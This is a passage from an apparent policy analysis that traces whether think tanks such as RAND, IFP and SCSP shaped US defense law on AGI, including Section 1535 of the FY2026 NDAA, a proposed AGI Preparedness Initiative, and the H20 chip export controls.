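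Fellowships put people into government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, places people with technical training in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. CNAS and CSIS host military officers who later return to their services, and RAND has a training program in technology policy. The Pentagon's 2026 ban on service members attending certain think tank programs suggests its leaders think such contact matters, or at least that they wanted to punish the hosts.

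Other people change jobs for longer periods. Before joining CNAS, Paul Scharre led the Pentagon group that drafted its 2012 directive on autonomous weapons. The fiscal 2026 NDAA requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of waiving that directive, according to *The NDAA*, an Institute for Law & AI commentary (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). Gregory C. Allen of CSIS previously worked on strategy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. RAND's Emma Borden and many of SCSP's staff also came from government. Caleb Watney left IFP for a funder.

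These careers make it easier for an institute to get a meeting with officials, but a former official may also bring the government's view of a problem into a think tank. Agreement between the two therefore doesn't show which one persuaded the other.

### The hearing of March 25, 2025

Rounds chaired the hearing where Mitre testified. The official record, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025), lists only one other senator as present, Jacky Rosen of Nevada. The subcommittee had just heard from Cyber Command, the research agency DARPA and the Pentagon's chief AI office in a closed session. The open hearing was about using AI in cyber operations, and Rounds's opening statement mentioned Xi Jinping and the Chinese developer DeepSeek but not AGI.

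Mitre presented his five problems to the senators as a possible "rubric" for judging the Pentagon's next National Defense Strategy. In a video that RAND published with the testimony, he also listed what he wanted from the government: national security staff who understand the current technology, military operators who experiment with it on adequate computers, and plans for contingencies such as a loss of control or a Chinese breakthrough. He did not propose a committee in the video or in the statement he read to the senators.

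The other two witnesses came from Scale AI and Cohere, both of which sell AI to governments. Dan Tadross of Scale AI, who had helped set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center while a Marine, said the committee had used several NDAAs to try to make the Pentagon prepare its data for AI, but that more remained to be done. His complaint suggests that a new section of the act may have only limited effect.

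Rounds had been interested in advanced AI for some time. Defense Daily's *SASC Cybersecurity Panel Witnesses Push Back Against Suggestion of Pause* describes an April 2023 hearing of the same subcommittee, where Rounds, then its ranking member, asked three witnesses about an open letter calling for a pause in cutting-edge AI development. All three, including RAND's president, Jason Matheny, advised against a pause. In May 2024, Rounds and the other three senators behind the forums published a roadmap that asked congressional committees to define AGI and assess its likelihood and risks. So by the time Mitre testified, Rounds had already endorsed something like the study he later put into a bill.

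### From the Rounds bill to Section 1535

On July 31, 2025, Rounds introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), which would have required the Secretary of Defense to create an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. Section 1535 of the fiscal 2026 NDAA, which became law on December 18, created a committee with much of the same structure under a different name. AGORA, a public archive, reproduces the final text in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

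The bill and the law give the committee the same members. The law lists 16 entries and the bill 11, but only because Congress gave each of six senior military officers a separate line. Both make the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chairs. The deadlines also match. The Secretary had until April 1, 2026, to set up the committee, its report is due on January 31, 2027, and it closes at the end of that year. Most of the changes are to the committee's duties.

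| Subject | Rounds bill | Section 1535 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Definition of AGI | Systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks | None |
| Policy | No separate duty | Write a policy for systems more advanced than any that exist, including any that approach or achieve AGI |
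| Adversaries | Assess their path toward the goal of AGI | Assess their uses of AI, including any pursuit of AGI |
| Human control | Ethical and policy guardrails | Adds technical guardrails and an assessment of whether people can override AI |
| Resources | Could include purchase commitments, loans and loan guarantees | Broad needs for money, staff and infrastructure |
| Meetings | No minimum | At least once every three months |

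The law mentions AGI four times but never defines it. This omission may matter most, because it lets the committee decide for itself whether AGI is decades away or already here. When lawmakers released the compromise text that December, DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* used a definition from IBM, under which AGI can match or exceed people "across any task". That definition is much stricter than the one Rounds had proposed, so a committee using it could postpone a good deal of work that it would have to start now under his.

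The law's wording on adversaries is better than the bill's. Rounds's wording assumed that America's rivals were aiming for AGI, but the evidence on China is mixed. Under the final wording, the committee can find that Beijing mostly wants AI for its factories and armed forces.

The new language on human control requires the committee only to propose guardrails that keep appropriate human decision-making "to the extent practical" and to assess whether people can override an AI system. It does not require any system to have an override. Still, the bill had been mainly about adopting AGI, while the law gives equal weight to governance and oversight.

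### What the sequence proves

The bill came four months after Mitre's testimony and became law less than five months later. This timing is consistent with the senator acting on Mitre's argument and persuading his colleagues, but he had cared about the subject since at least 2023 and might have introduced the bill anyway.

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the NDAA on July 9, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, three weeks before Rounds introduced his separate bill. If the provision was already in the committee's text, the idea predates the July 31 bill. The March 14 proposal date in AGORA, eleven days before Mitre testified, is probably when a senator introduced the unrelated bill that Congress later used to carry the NDAA.

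Shared text would be better evidence, but Mitre's most distinctive phrases, such as "wonder weapon" and "malicious mentor", appear in neither the bill nor the law. Some of his themes do appear, including the technology's trajectory and the threat from adversaries, though almost anyone writing about AGI and defense would cover those.

The name of the body in Rounds's bill is closer to SCSP's advice than to Mitre's. In a January 2025 memo, SCSP asked for an AGI steering committee and cheap public loans, and Rounds's bill included a steering committee and mentioned loans. But SCSP wanted its committee to launch AGI programs and report to the president, while Rounds wanted a Pentagon committee to study AGI. Steering committees are also common at the Pentagon. Basumallik and colleagues mention earlier ones on software modernization and autonomous systems.

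An acknowledgment would also help show where the provision came from, but bills rarely include them. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, claims that it "helped shape both House and Senate versions" of the provision. It describes the final text as a merger of Section 1626 of the Senate's NDAA and Section 235 of the House's. Because Section 1535 also drew on a House provision, an account that traces it only from Mitre through Rounds is incomplete.

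ARI's claim is plausible, partly because it describes different roles for different provisions. ARI says it "directly advocated" for a section on AI security and helped another survive negotiations between the House and Senate. However, advocacy groups have an incentive to take credit for successes, and ARI doesn't publish a draft or name anyone in Congress who used its ideas. A dated draft or an account from a congressional staff member would settle much of the question, and RAND would need the same kind of evidence to claim influence.

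Mitre gave the senator who later introduced the bill a serious case for planning. This may have made it easier for the senator to act, but nothing in the texts shows that it led to the bill. The evidence that RAND influenced the 2023 executive order is much stronger, because RAND acknowledged helping with it.

A match between think tank proposals and law can often suggest influence without proving it, as the same NDAA shows. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a section that directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by foreign states. Several of the institutes had argued for such security improvements, but so had people in the AI industry, and the agency's job already included protecting sensitive systems.

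### Whether the committee exists

The Pentagon had until April 1, 2026, to establish the committee. As of June 30, according to Basumallik and colleagues, no public materials indicated whether it had done so or whether the committee had met. The department may still have met the deadline, since the law doesn't require it to announce the committee.

In March, Senator Jim Banks asked Secretary Hegseth to brief congressional staff on the committee within 60 days. On May 14, six weeks after the deadline for setting up the committee, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, gave a House subcommittee a detailed account of the department's AI work. By law, his post carries a seat on the committee, yet his *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley 2026) mentions neither the committee nor AGI. It describes a platform with more than 1.2 million users, AI-supported targeting and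 plans for new data centers. The omission suggests that AGI was not what he most wanted to discuss with Congress, though it doesn't show that the committee had never met.

One of those plans resembles SCSP's proposed computing cluster on a military base. Stanley describes computing centers of at least 100 megawatts on the department's land, which could train very large models on classified data. He cites Chinese spending and Iranian attacks on data centers in the Gulf as reasons for the plan, but doesn't credit a think tank. The military needs computing power and owns a lot of land, so it could easily have had the idea itself.

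The committee has not yet published its report, which is not due until January 31, 2027. The report may be weak. Congress gave the committee no staff or budget, and Basumallik and colleagues calculate that it might meet only three or four times before the deadline. They worry that its very senior members will delegate the work to people with less authority, who might write a report that satisfies Congress but leaves the hard disagreements for later. They also think members could use the 11 months between the report and the committee's closure to put the findings into practice, if Congress kept asking about them.

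The department may have few people to lend to a committee. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, examined the Pentagon office that has overseen the responsible use of AI since 2022. As of February 2026, that office had filled only three of its ten authorized positions.

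The administration has also created a more prominent body, a White House task force that President Trump announced on October 4, 2026 (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). One of its leaders is Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, whose post also gives him a seat on the Section 1535 committee. The two bodies could share work, but the task force answers to the president and his chief of staff, and creating it doesn't fulfill the NDAA requirement.

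Trump also told the federal government to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate. The change will make the institutes' influence harder to trace, because they use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, while the government may now use nearly the same word for routine software, such as programs that sort invoices. Counting how often the word appears in official documents will therefore overstate how seriously the government takes AGI.

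### The proposed AGI Preparedness Initiative

In June 2026, Representative Harrigan of North Carolina offered an amendment to the fiscal 2027 NDAA that would go much further than Section 1535. His text, U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would create an AGI Preparedness Initiative under the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. The initiative would have to:

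- define tiers of AGI for the department's own use
- run wargames and tabletop exercises on AGI crises, and write plans for responding to them
- set up a team to track Chinese progress toward AGI
- prepare ways to protect model weights from well-funded adversaries
- assess the value of a secure, Pentagon-led project to develop AGI

Most of this resembles ideas in the institutes' reports. SCSP also treats AGI as a series of levels, RAND runs such exercises, and the last item turns the US-China commission's proposal for a Manhattan Project into a question for study. But these similarities are only between ideas, and the amendment has a much closer match elsewhere.

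On March 27, less than three months earlier, With Honor Action (2026), a group that supports military veterans in politics, had sent 20 suggestions for the NDAA to its Senate allies and the members of the Senate Armed Services Committee. The letter included draft legislation for an AGI Preparedness Initiative, which Harrigan's amendment repeats almost word for word. The amendment renumbers some paragraphs, moves a passage on export controls and corrects a grammatical error. Both texts require at least half of the initiative's technical staff to have graduate-level education or equivalent experience, and require that staff be able to spend at least 90 days working at leading AI laboratories.

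Two people would not write so many identical clauses independently, so the matching text is evidence of a connection, which the Mitre case lacks. It doesn't show who wrote the text. With Honor Action may have drafted it and passed it to Harrigan, his office may have drafted it and asked the group for support, or a third organization may have given it to both. In its letter, the group says it endorses several pieces of legislation every year, and many of its other suggestions are bills that members of Congress had already introduced. The AGI proposal has no bill number, so its origin remains unclear.

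The amendment would fix some weaknesses in Section 1535. The chief AI officer would have to set measurable benchmarks within 180 days, and the Pentagon would report on progress every year. The amendment also defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human experts across a wide variety of domains, including weapons of mass destruction, hacking, persuasion and self-improvement. A system might meet this definition but be unable to do most office jobs, which is reasonable for a department that cares mainly about danger. But the amendment doesn't specify an amount of funding, and it would give another large task to a department that already has trouble filling its AI oversight posts.

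It is unclear whether the House voted on the amendment. Harrigan submitted it to the Rules Committee, which decides which amendments reach the floor, and many never do. House Armed Services Committee text for the same NDAA included AI sections on deploying models quickly and on updating the policy for autonomous systems. In July, Basumallik and colleagues wrote that the AI provisions in the draft acts covered autonomous weapons, procurement and adversaries' AI capabilities. They did not mention an AGI initiative.

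### IFP's advice and the AI Action Plan

IFP's submission allows a second test, because the White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, four months after IFP wrote. IFP made specific requests and named many of the legal powers officials could use to carry them out. That makes a submission more useful to a busy official than a general argument, and makes it easier to check what happened to the requests.

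| IFP's proposal, March 2025 | AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| "Special Compute Zones" for very large data centers, with fast permits in return for strong security | Opens federal land to data centers and speeds up permits, but without the zones or that exchange | Partial |
| A national security mission for the AI Safety Institute, which would report to senior security officials | Has CAISI, the renamed institute, evaluate frontier models for national security risks | Close on the mission |
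| A pilot data center, built and run by the Pentagon, that could withstand routine attacks by the most capable states | New technical standards for high-security military and intelligence data centers | Partial |

The table makes IFP look fairly successful, but a submission with many proposals is bound to match a long plan somewhere. IFP's has 12 headed recommendations. If each had a one-in-four chance of appearing in some form without IFP's help (an invented figure), the expected number of matches would be

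12 × 0.25 = 3.

Some of these ideas already had support elsewhere. AI companies wanted faster permits for their data centers, and the Commerce Department had already renamed the AI Safety Institute in June. IFP took the security standard for its pilot data center from a RAND report. An idea can reach the White House from RAND this way without being credited to RAND, though the plan went no further than standards. IFP was still asking for a secure government facility in August 2026.

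The White House's omissions are more informative. Its plan took up two of IFP's measures without the incentives IFP had attached to them. IFP wanted to offer faster permits in exchange for strong security, because a company that spends heavily on protecting its models may fall behind competitors that don't. The plan offered faster permits without requiring that level of security. It also asked officials to explore using location verification to keep advanced chips out of the wrong countries, but left out IFP's proposal to lower the number of chips that buyers in smuggling hotspots could get freely and then allow more if the chips could report their location.

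IFP asked the Commerce Department to restrict exports to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier controls. The H20 is worse than Nvidia's H100 at initial training, but IFP said it was 20 percent faster at running finished models because it moves data to and from memory more quickly. IFP suggested limiting memory bandwidth to two terabytes per second. The best Chinese chip reached 1.6 and the H20 reached 4.0, so the limit would have stopped Nvidia from selling China chips much better than China could already make.

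In April 2025, a month after IFP's submission, the government began requiring a license to sell the H20 to China. This in practice stopped the sales, as IFP had wanted. But in July, the month the AI Action Plan came out, the government told Nvidia that it would grant the licenses. It later approved sales of the H200, a considerably more powerful chip.

IFP probably didn't cause the April restriction by itself, since other analysts had also called for one. If IFP's arguments helped, their effect lasted about three months against Nvidia's lobbying and the administration's view that China should stay dependent on American technology. IFP had conceded part of that case in its submission, warning that broad bans weaken American companies abroad and encourage foreign competitors. Officials could have read the submission carefully and still decided that the sales were worth the risk.

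The proposals that lasted were easier for industry to accept. Faster permits help the companies that build data centers, and government testing costs them little, whereas a ban on the H20 would have cost Nvidia billions of dollars in sales. This is a small sample, and the government has not always sided with chip companies. Its November 2026 rule against Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips came three months after IFP recommended tighter controls on such access, though the US-China commission shared the concern.
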